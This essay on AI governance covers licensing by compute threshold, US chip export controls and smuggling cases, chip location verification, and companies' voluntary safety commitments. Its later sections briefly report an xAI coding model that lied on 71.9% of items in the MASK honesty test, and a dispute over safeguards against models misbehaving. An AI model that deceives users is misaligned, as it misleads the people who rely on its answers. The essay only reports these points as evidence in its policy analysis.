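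The transcript check is much less secure than the sampling. It builds on a technique called proof of learning, and by 2023 other researchers had shown how to forge transcripts that passed the original version. Shavit's proposal needs an even stronger check, because a cheating developer knows the true transcript and might spend more on faking another than the original run cost. The paper leaves this as an open problem. Shavit also had no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay exempt at first. Software can now usually make that distinction, though perhaps not when a customer disguises the work.

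Some of the hardware already exists. Nvidia's main training chips include secure cryptographic modules, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would work only while they held a cryptographic licence, so a regulator could in principle disable them without seizing them. None of this is a working system yet, so regulators still depend on the figures that developers report. Chips sold in the meantime without such features add to the number that inspectors could not check by Shavit's method.

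### Cheaper training and scattered chips

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing AI in June 2023 in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the licence, and that monitoring data centres would catch them only while training stayed expensive. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell 44-fold. Training Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of mid-2023, took two months on 384 chips and cost less than $1 million by their estimate. The memo would not have required a licence to gather those chips, and by a rough calculation the run used less than a hundredth of the memo's training threshold.

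They are right about any fixed level of capability. If language models followed the same trend, one that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ in seven years, and 1,000 chips could perform those in six weeks. The regulator could keep its threshold and no longer cover such models, or lower it and try to police far more people. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing would delay the spread of dangerous models by a few years at most. A supporter of the memo could accept that, since a few years may be enough to repair vulnerable software or tighten controls on dangerous materials before a new ability spreads. But this defends licensing only as a way to delay dangerous models, while the memo's comparison with nuclear non-proliferation implies more than delay.

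Developers can also split a training run across several sites. According to the memo, training over the internet was likely to be possible but costly, and techniques for using several sites have improved since. At the rate assumed in the table, reaching the memo's training threshold takes about 18,000 chips running for 100 days. Nineteen owners with just under 1,000 chips each could therefore cross it together without any of them needing a chip licence. Counting chips by customer instead of by owner would close much of this gap, but cloud providers would have to verify their customers' identities and share that information with each other.

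Computation at the time of use is a harder problem, because it makes a model more capable after training, when the training licence no longer applies. A model trained below the threshold may then match one trained above it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026), in *Beyond FLOPs*, criticise the use of operation counts to classify models in law. Other critics call the numbers arbitrary. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10²⁶ were the size of model needed to cure cancer, ABC News reported. Under the memo, the developer could still train that model after passing a review, which would take time. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats training compute as an indicator of risk. A threshold used only to choose which developers to examine can be cruder than one used to judge which are dangerous.

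The export rule of January 2025 set a moving threshold. According to Perkins Coie, it exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than needed to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold rose as open models improved. It also covered a closed model built on an open one, but only if the further training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. A domestic licence could copy both ideas, but the threshold would keep rising even if the open models had themselves become dangerous.

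### Competition and capture

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), draws on experience with more than three million radio licences. Broadcasters originally had to serve public aims such as fairness and a diversity of voices. At the industry's urging, regulators gradually weakened or dropped many of those duties, while licence holders kept their protection from competitors. The former chairman expects AI licences to enrich established companies in the same way.

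Unlike safety licences, radio licences have to exclude people, because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. An agency could grant a safety licence to every applicant that met the conditions. Cost might still keep newcomers out. Guha and colleagues cite a median of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, in an industry known for limited competition. The memo responds that its duties would fall only on a small number of developers with ample resources. That was plausible when few firms had 1,000 chips, but it will stop being true if nobody updates the threshold.

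Having fewer developers would also create dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that if thousands of products run on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, and a job applicant whom the model rejects at one employer may be rejected at every other. This worry is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody could enforce a licence, since an unenforceable rule wouldn't keep many rivals out. Both could still be partly true if honest start-ups gave up while evaders carried on. The public would then get the drawbacks of licensing with little of the protection.

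They also see the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, and Microsoft's president took a similar position soon afterwards. The request alone proves little, because a careful firm that wants its rivals bound would ask for the same law as a dominant firm that wants newcomers shut out. The two cases differ in whether a newcomer can afford to meet the conditions and whether the established firms get to write them.

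Brookings also sees a difficulty with freely available models, which it compares to pirate radio. The FCC once shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The FCC can find a pirate station by its signal, but someone running a downloaded model at home gives off no signal to trace. Brookings would prefer a new agency that sets standards for the effects of all AI products, large or small. This approach deals with fraud and discrimination better than the memo's proposal does, but it does less about a model that could help someone make a weapon, because a penalty after the harm comes too late.

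### Judging whether a model is safe

Guha and colleagues doubt that an agency would know what to test. A car's crash test imitates common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate, and even its developer may not know what people will do with it. Developers also keep changing their models, so the agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has some experience with updates to AI products. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and it has begun to explore approving limited future updates in advance. But those devices have narrow purposes. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took 10.1 months in 2018, and a frontier model might well have a successor within that time.

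Carpenter and Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug-style approval fits AI poorly in other ways. Regulators would struggle to define the product they were approving, and the possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to reliably estimate their probability.

The memo concedes much of this. It treats chip tracking as administrative work on well-understood hardware, but calls model evaluation "a complex problem at the leading edge of research". Smith, who favours licensing, wrote in 2024 that even leading developers were still discovering safety problems and new abilities in models after release. Without dependable tests, an agency would have to approve models it didn't understand or refuse them on guesswork, and a company could fairly contest either decision.

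A shortage of staff is a smaller problem than the lack of a reliable safety test for general-purpose models. Smith notes that the Department of Energy has national laboratories with high-performance computers and experience with nuclear secrets, and that the Department of Commerce already administers export controls on hardware. Guha and colleagues worry that a single new agency would duplicate such expertise or fail to draw on it, and that the government would have trouble hiring and keeping technical people. Higher pay and a clear mandate could help with hiring and retention, but they would not produce a reliable test.

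The licences for chips and training depend less on such a test. An inspector can check whether a data centre protects its weights from theft, knows its customers and has reported its largest training runs. For the models themselves, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* favours reports of harmful incidents and outside audits supervised by government. These would let officials learn about risks and verify companies' claims without drastically expanding their own capacity. A government could begin with these measures and postpone the power to refuse a release until it had standards it could defend in court.

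## US chip export controls as a test of tracking hardware

American law requires no licence to own AI chips or train a model, but since October 2022 it has required one to export the most powerful chips to China. No government has made a larger attempt to control who holds AI chips. The 2023 licensing memo described chip tracking as administrative work on well-understood hardware. The export controls show how well that work succeeds when officials can refuse licences and fine or prosecute violators, but buyers badly want the chips.

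### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The strictest class covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as some smaller chips with high performance for their size. Servers that contain these chips also need a licence.

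Whoever exports the chip, re-exports it from a second country or transfers it to someone else within a foreign country must apply for the licence. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but the rules also cover foreign-made chips that use American technology, as the Compute Law Blog explains. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the firm takes delivery elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

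For about three years, BIS presumed that it would refuse export applications for China. That changed after President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" there, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* recounts. Since January 2026, BIS has judged applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips do not.

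Applicants for an export licence must certify that enough chips remain available in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, also requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the country, and the recipient to screen its customers for unauthorised remote users. The applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume among the conditions.

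Nearly all of this happens before the chip ships. Afterwards, BIS depends on what sellers, customers and informants tell it. According to Ansari, the controls rest on the assumption that someone can verify a chip's use after its sale, detect its diversion through a third country, and stop restricted firms from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips, but the controls themselves provide no means of doing any of this.

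### How many chips reach China anyway

Nobody has a count of the AI chips smuggled to China. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its analysts relied on public reports of smuggling. This method misses cases that journalists and prosecutors never heard about, and it can count the same chips twice if several middlemen advertise them.

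Drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China within three months of the US tightening its controls. At roughly $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 20,000 chips in a quarter, or 80,000 in a year at that rate, which is well inside the CNAS range. This agreement makes the estimates slightly more credible, though both rely on the same visible part of the market.

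Whether 140,000 chips is a lot depends on the purpose of the controls. If the chips were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks, so the controls haven't kept China below the thresholds that American law uses. But smugglers sell to many buyers, and 140,000 H100s is only 6% to 14% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. Controls that let this many chips through could still keep a rival's laboratories well behind in scale, but they would be a poor way to make sure that no one there trains a dangerous model.

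### From detection to penalty

BIS is small for the job. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. It has between 500 and 600 staff, who also handle other exports, including machine tools, software and aircraft parts. CNAS noted in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia, through which many of the suspected shipments pass. With so few inspectors, BIS can't visit many data centres and will learn of most violations from tips, customs records, the press or the chip companies.

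The cases that do come to light have grown quickly:

- In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The government had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.
- In March 2026 it charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers under the scheme, and that at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of 2025.
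- On 8 December 2026 it unsealed an indictment that accuses the head of a Chinese electronics company of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China. According to AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), the executive allegedly acted for Megaspeed, a customer of Nvidia's based in Singapore. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, connects the indictment with the earlier Super Micro allegations.

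The accusations against Super Micro's associates and in the Megaspeed indictment are unproven, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The sums still give some idea of how much enforcement misses. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion, and the $50 million seized in the Texas case is a little over 1% of that. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is more than ten times BIS's yearly budget.

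Attribution is slow because each sale can add another company between Nvidia and the final user. The Megaspeed investigation has also become a political dispute. House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Proving a violation is even harder because the government usually has to show what a seller knew. The export regulations help somewhat by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a seller can't escape liability by avoiding questions. Prosecutors still need documents and witnesses, many of them in countries where an American subpoena has no force.

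The penalties are heavy when the government can prove a violation. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a firm from receiving American exports or put it on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that suppliers may ship to only with a licence. For a company such as Nvidia or a large cloud provider, losing access to American technology would be worse than almost any fine.

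The earlier example about fines shows roughly how much detection this requires. Suppose a dealer buys $100 million of servers and sells them in China for $150 million. The maximum civil penalty on the purchase is $200 million, so the expected fine exceeds the $50 million profit once the chance of paying it passes 25%. The chance can reach that level for a firm with a public address and a bank account in the United States, but it is far lower for a shell company that dissolves before investigators arrive.

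The largest financial penalties have therefore gone to established firms, over products other than AI chips. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Applied Materials, which makes chip-production equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over shipments to a Chinese chip manufacturer. An industry association could have expelled either company, but it couldn't have forced them to pay those sums or searched a warehouse. These powers are an advantage of government enforcement, but they work best against firms with something to lose, and smugglers tend to have little to lose.

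### Renting the chips instead

Until November 2026, a Chinese laboratory could use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting computing time abroad. An exporter needed a licence to ship the chips to a Chinese firm in Malaysia, for example, but a data centre there under other ownership could buy them and sell computing time to the same firm. The chips stayed where BIS had allowed them to go. The House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 for a Remote Access Security Act to close this gap, according to Introl, but BIS acted first with a rule that took effect on 19 November.

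BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) bases licence requirements on how a chip will be used. Sellers must apply for a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator must apply. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Data centres that already served such firms had 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future shipments. BIS exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

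The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At the speeds used in the earlier table of training times, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is low enough to cover any serious attempt at frontier training in one place. Networked data centres that work as a single unit count together. Finishing such a run in 100 days at unlinked sites, each just below the limit, would take nearly 40 sites, and unlinked sites are badly suited to a single training run. Running a finished model for users is much easier to divide up, so the threshold will probably restrain training more than everyday use.

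The same rule requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. The prospect of these penalties gives governments a reason to help with enforcement, and their inspectors can enter buildings that BIS cannot.

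BIS expects the rule to make it harder for Chinese firms to train advanced models on American chips. A hardware licence could therefore slow a frontier developer outside the country that issues it. The size of the effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants, since it will consider applications case by case, and on how much computing power Chinese firms can still rent below the threshold. The need for the rule suggests that the controls left a substantial gap during their first four years.

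Cloud providers now have to do much of the checking. They know who pays the bill and how many chips the customer uses, which is more than BIS knows. But billing records may not show who owns the customer, and a customer can still split its work among several providers.

### Tracking a chip after its sale

Most proposals for better enforcement try to replace a seller's promise with evidence about the chip itself. *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, a short memo to the Commerce Department, recommends registering chips and reporting every transfer, much as the Asterisk essay did. This would help most with identifying who diverted a chip. If a chip turned up in China, officials could look up its serial number and start with the last registered holder. A smuggler could file a false report, but prosecutors could then charge the false statement, which is usually simpler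 to prove than an international conspiracy.

The memo would add location verification to check what holders report. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives after t seconds and the signal travels at v kilometres per second, the chip is at most v × t / 2 kilometres away.

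In optical fibre, v is about 200,000 kilometres per second. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a correct reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Hainan, in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland. The conclusion would hold even if the signal had travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, because the limit would then be 1,500 kilometres.

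A slow reply is much less informative. A delay of 40 milliseconds could mean that the chip is 4,000 kilometres away, or that it is next door on a congested network. A chip with no outside connection won't reply. Regulators would therefore use the test to clear most chips quickly and send inspectors to check the rest, which could let a small staff monitor considerably more chips. The method also depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. The test doesn't show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese laboratory rents would pass.

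Sources disagree on whether the chip industry could supply this at scale. The memo says that developers have built a working prototype and that the technique creates no privacy risk or back door. The Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that the company could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and he co-sponsors the bill that would require the tracking. Still, a company has an obvious motive to publicly call a costly requirement impossible, and little reason to exaggerate its abilities to a supporter of the bill.

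Rewards for informants would need no new hardware. The memo proposes paying informants out of penalties and offering them protection and confidentiality. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, already pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same share of a $200 million export penalty would be $20 million to $60 million, enough to tempt an employee or middleman to come forward. Smuggling on this scale needs drivers, warehouse staff, accountants and engineers, so many people could inform. But the reward depends on the government collecting the penalty, so it would be weakest against shell companies with nothing to seize. A fixed payment from public funds would avoid that problem.

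### The Chip Security Act

In December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of chip tracking through the Chip Security Act, which had been under discussion since May 2025. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package of chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 9 December the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The defence bill also included the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment.

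The tracking requirement may be weaker than it sounds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examined the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips and let the department choose the mechanism. The options included location signals and "periodic" audits at the customer's site. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditor is coming can move the evidence first, and that nuclear inspectors use short notice for this reason. The objection is sound, and Shavit's random inspections of chips would fail for the same reason if owners could predict the sample.

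The department's choice will matter more than the act's passage. Newsroom America describes company attestations as a further option in the draft. If BIS accepts those, it will get more signed promises from sellers and customers whose promises it already can't check. Requiring location signals would give it evidence that doesn't depend on their honesty. Either way, the March version applies to chips that are exported or change hands, so chips already in foreign data centres could remain outside it for years.

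### What changes of policy do to a control

American policy on AI chips has reversed or shifted direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China |
| November 2023 | Licence requirement extends to Chinese firms' operations in other countries |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
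| January 2026 | H200-class chips for China move from presumed refusal to case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | BIS states that the 2023 requirement for Chinese firms abroad still applies |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for large-scale remote use, and formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule |

The most obvious damage came in May 2025, when BIS announced that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule had restated some older requirements as well as adding new ones, so sellers could wonder which still applied. Quartz (2026) describes the resulting concern that Chinese companies had bought Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS maintained a year later that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. That may be right in law, but a prosecutor will find it harder to prove that a seller knowingly broke a rule when the regulator had left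 its status unclear. Morrison Foerster considers some of the November rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals open to challenge.

Tightening export controls also can't fully undo the effects of loosening them. Chips that a Chinese firm buys during a permissive year will keep working for several more, and BIS can't recall them. A buyer who expects stricter rules has good reason to stock up beforehand. Sellers have less reason to spend money on compliance systems for a rule that may not last, particularly when lobbying costs less. The Business Times reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House backing, to remove a related measure called the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. Governments can abandon rules just as companies can abandon voluntary commitments, and a government's reversal applies to every company at once.

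### Stopping a rival and registering a holder

A domestic register of AI chips would be easier to enforce than the export controls in most respects. Inspectors could enter the buildings where the chips are kept, and the owners would have assets to lose and be subject to American courts. Most importantly, owners could lawfully keep their chips after declaring them. Smugglers profit because the export controls make chips scarce in China, whereas someone who can buy the same chip openly at home has little reason to pay extra for an unregistered one. That advantage would shrink if registration were the first step towards refusing permission to train, because developers who expected refusal would again be willing to pay extra for unregistered chips.

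Missing some chips also does less harm to a domestic register than to an export control. Each smuggled chip adds a little to a rival's total, which makes the export control less effective. A register meant to find frontier training runs can miss thousands of chips in small clusters and still serve its purpose, as long as nobody assembles tens of thousands of them undetected. The smuggling estimates therefore don't show that a domestic register would miss a similar share of the chips that matter for finding those runs.

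The record of export controls does count against a register that covers only one country. A developer could move to a country without a register and use lawfully shipped chips over the internet, with no need for smuggling. BIS took four years to require a licence for remote use. A domestic register would also begin without a list of the chips already in use. BIS licenses exports, so it has few records of chips that never left the United States, and owners would have to declare millions of them before an inspector could notice that any were missing.

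## What companies did with their voluntary safety commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had requested from AI developers. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. There was no penalty for breaking them, whereas officials who run export controls can seize chips and prosecute sellers.

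### The White House commitments

The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can do, where they fall short and how they performed in safety tests
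- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand it

The text left out the hardest decisions. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it didn't say how test results should affect a release or when a company should publish a model's weights. A company could therefore find a dangerous ability in its model, report it and release the model anyway without clearly violating its commitments.

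The most thorough check on compliance came two years later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

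Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The worst results were for securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Results on individual indicators varied even more:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
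| Report unsuitable uses of its models | 15 |
| Share information about risks through such a forum | 7 |
| Test for every type of risk that the commitments list | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect that the July group's ordinary business was already closer to what the commitments asked for. Inflection's result also suggests that the type of company mattered more than the signing date. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%, while the other six July signatories, all large developers in an industry body called the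 Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%.

### What a score based on disclosure can show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Companies have a fair reason for silence, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief, and only the commitment on public reporting promised publication. The 17% average is therefore weak evidence of poor security. Still, at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

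The scores can also overstate what companies did. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where the company also did things that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The average was 84% among the eight companies that do make them.

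The study also did not measure what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Few companies would sell a product without telling customers what it does.

The study is stronger evidence about enforcement. Eighteen months after the first signatures, four researchers who read hundreds of documents often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Rivals may learn a little more from gossip and former employees, but they face much the same difficulty. This weakens the threat of retaliation on which cooperation in the repeated game depends. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and suggest that each signatory publish an account of what it has done within six months.

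### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework that identified levels of risk and the precautions it would take at each one. This promise was easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, seven of which signed the voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks. French developer Mistral and Chinese developer Z.ai signed but had not published one by June 2026, two years after the summit. Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed.

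Elon Musk's company xAI issued a draft safety policy in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its deadline, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to company safety policies. The August version contained an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

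Other cases turn on how to read the rules. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics who studied the text found no ambiguity. (The Midas Project also alleges that the release broke California's AI law.)

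The same month, Google released an upgraded Gemini 3 reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when performance increases materially. A spokesperson first pointed to the earlier model's evaluations, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that the upgraded mode had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

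Gallagher's employer exists to find such failures, and Google may well have tested the upgrade properly in private. But nobody outside the companies had the authority to settle either dispute before release. Even an honest company will tend to read an unclear rule in its own favour if it wrote the rule and is the only judge of whether it complied.

### Clauses about rivals

Some frameworks explicitly allow for less careful competitors. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

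The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* adds conditions. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that a rival had done this. It could then lower its safeguards in that area of risk only if it judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

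The rationale for the clause is that safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous alternative is available. If a would-be poisoner can get the same help from another company's model, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents little harm, while strict safeguards still slow releases and turn away some legitimate users. On this view, a company should care about how much danger its own model adds, and the clause would only let OpenAI drop precautions that no longer did much good.

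If several companies reason this way, the weakest developer could set the standard for everyone. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100, and three developers scored 90, 80 and 40. The first two could both drop to 41 and still have stronger safeguards than the third. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met, and once one dangerous model is on the market, it is easy to claim that another would add little harm.

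In terms of the payoff table, OpenAI's clause lets it defect if a rival defects first. The clause might also discourage the rival from defecting, since the rival could no longer count on exploiting a careful competitor for long. However, OpenAI doesn't present the clause as a threat, and it would make a poor one. Confirming a rival's conduct takes time, which weakens any retaliation, and the public would bear much of the harm.

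### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic went further than its competitors in September 2023, when it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, the company would adopt stricter safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar frameworks within months.

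On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version. The new version lists the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do and, separately, a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For the most capable systems, Anthropic's recommendations differ greatly from its own plans. Once AI can do the work of a top research team, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish reports. This is mostly work that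 might or might not achieve the result it recommends.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models became available before longer laboratory trials had ended. The US government had moved towards economic competition and away from safety rules. And one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for future models. RAND had described its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible".

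The central reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Gallagher recounts that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

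Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that it is alone in having, or being about to have, a highly capable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if it has to.

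Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is firm A's situation when firm B defects. Both also depend on evidence about competitors, so Anthropic has no duty to wait when it can't tell what they are doing. In April 2026 the company added that it might pause in other cases too, and the July 2026 version says it "would strongly consider" doing so. The company would still make that decision at the time, when a pause would be most expensive.

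*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, adds that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But if finding a danger would force a company to stop, its testers have a reason not to find any. A softer commitment reduces that pressure, and so would having outsiders run the tests.

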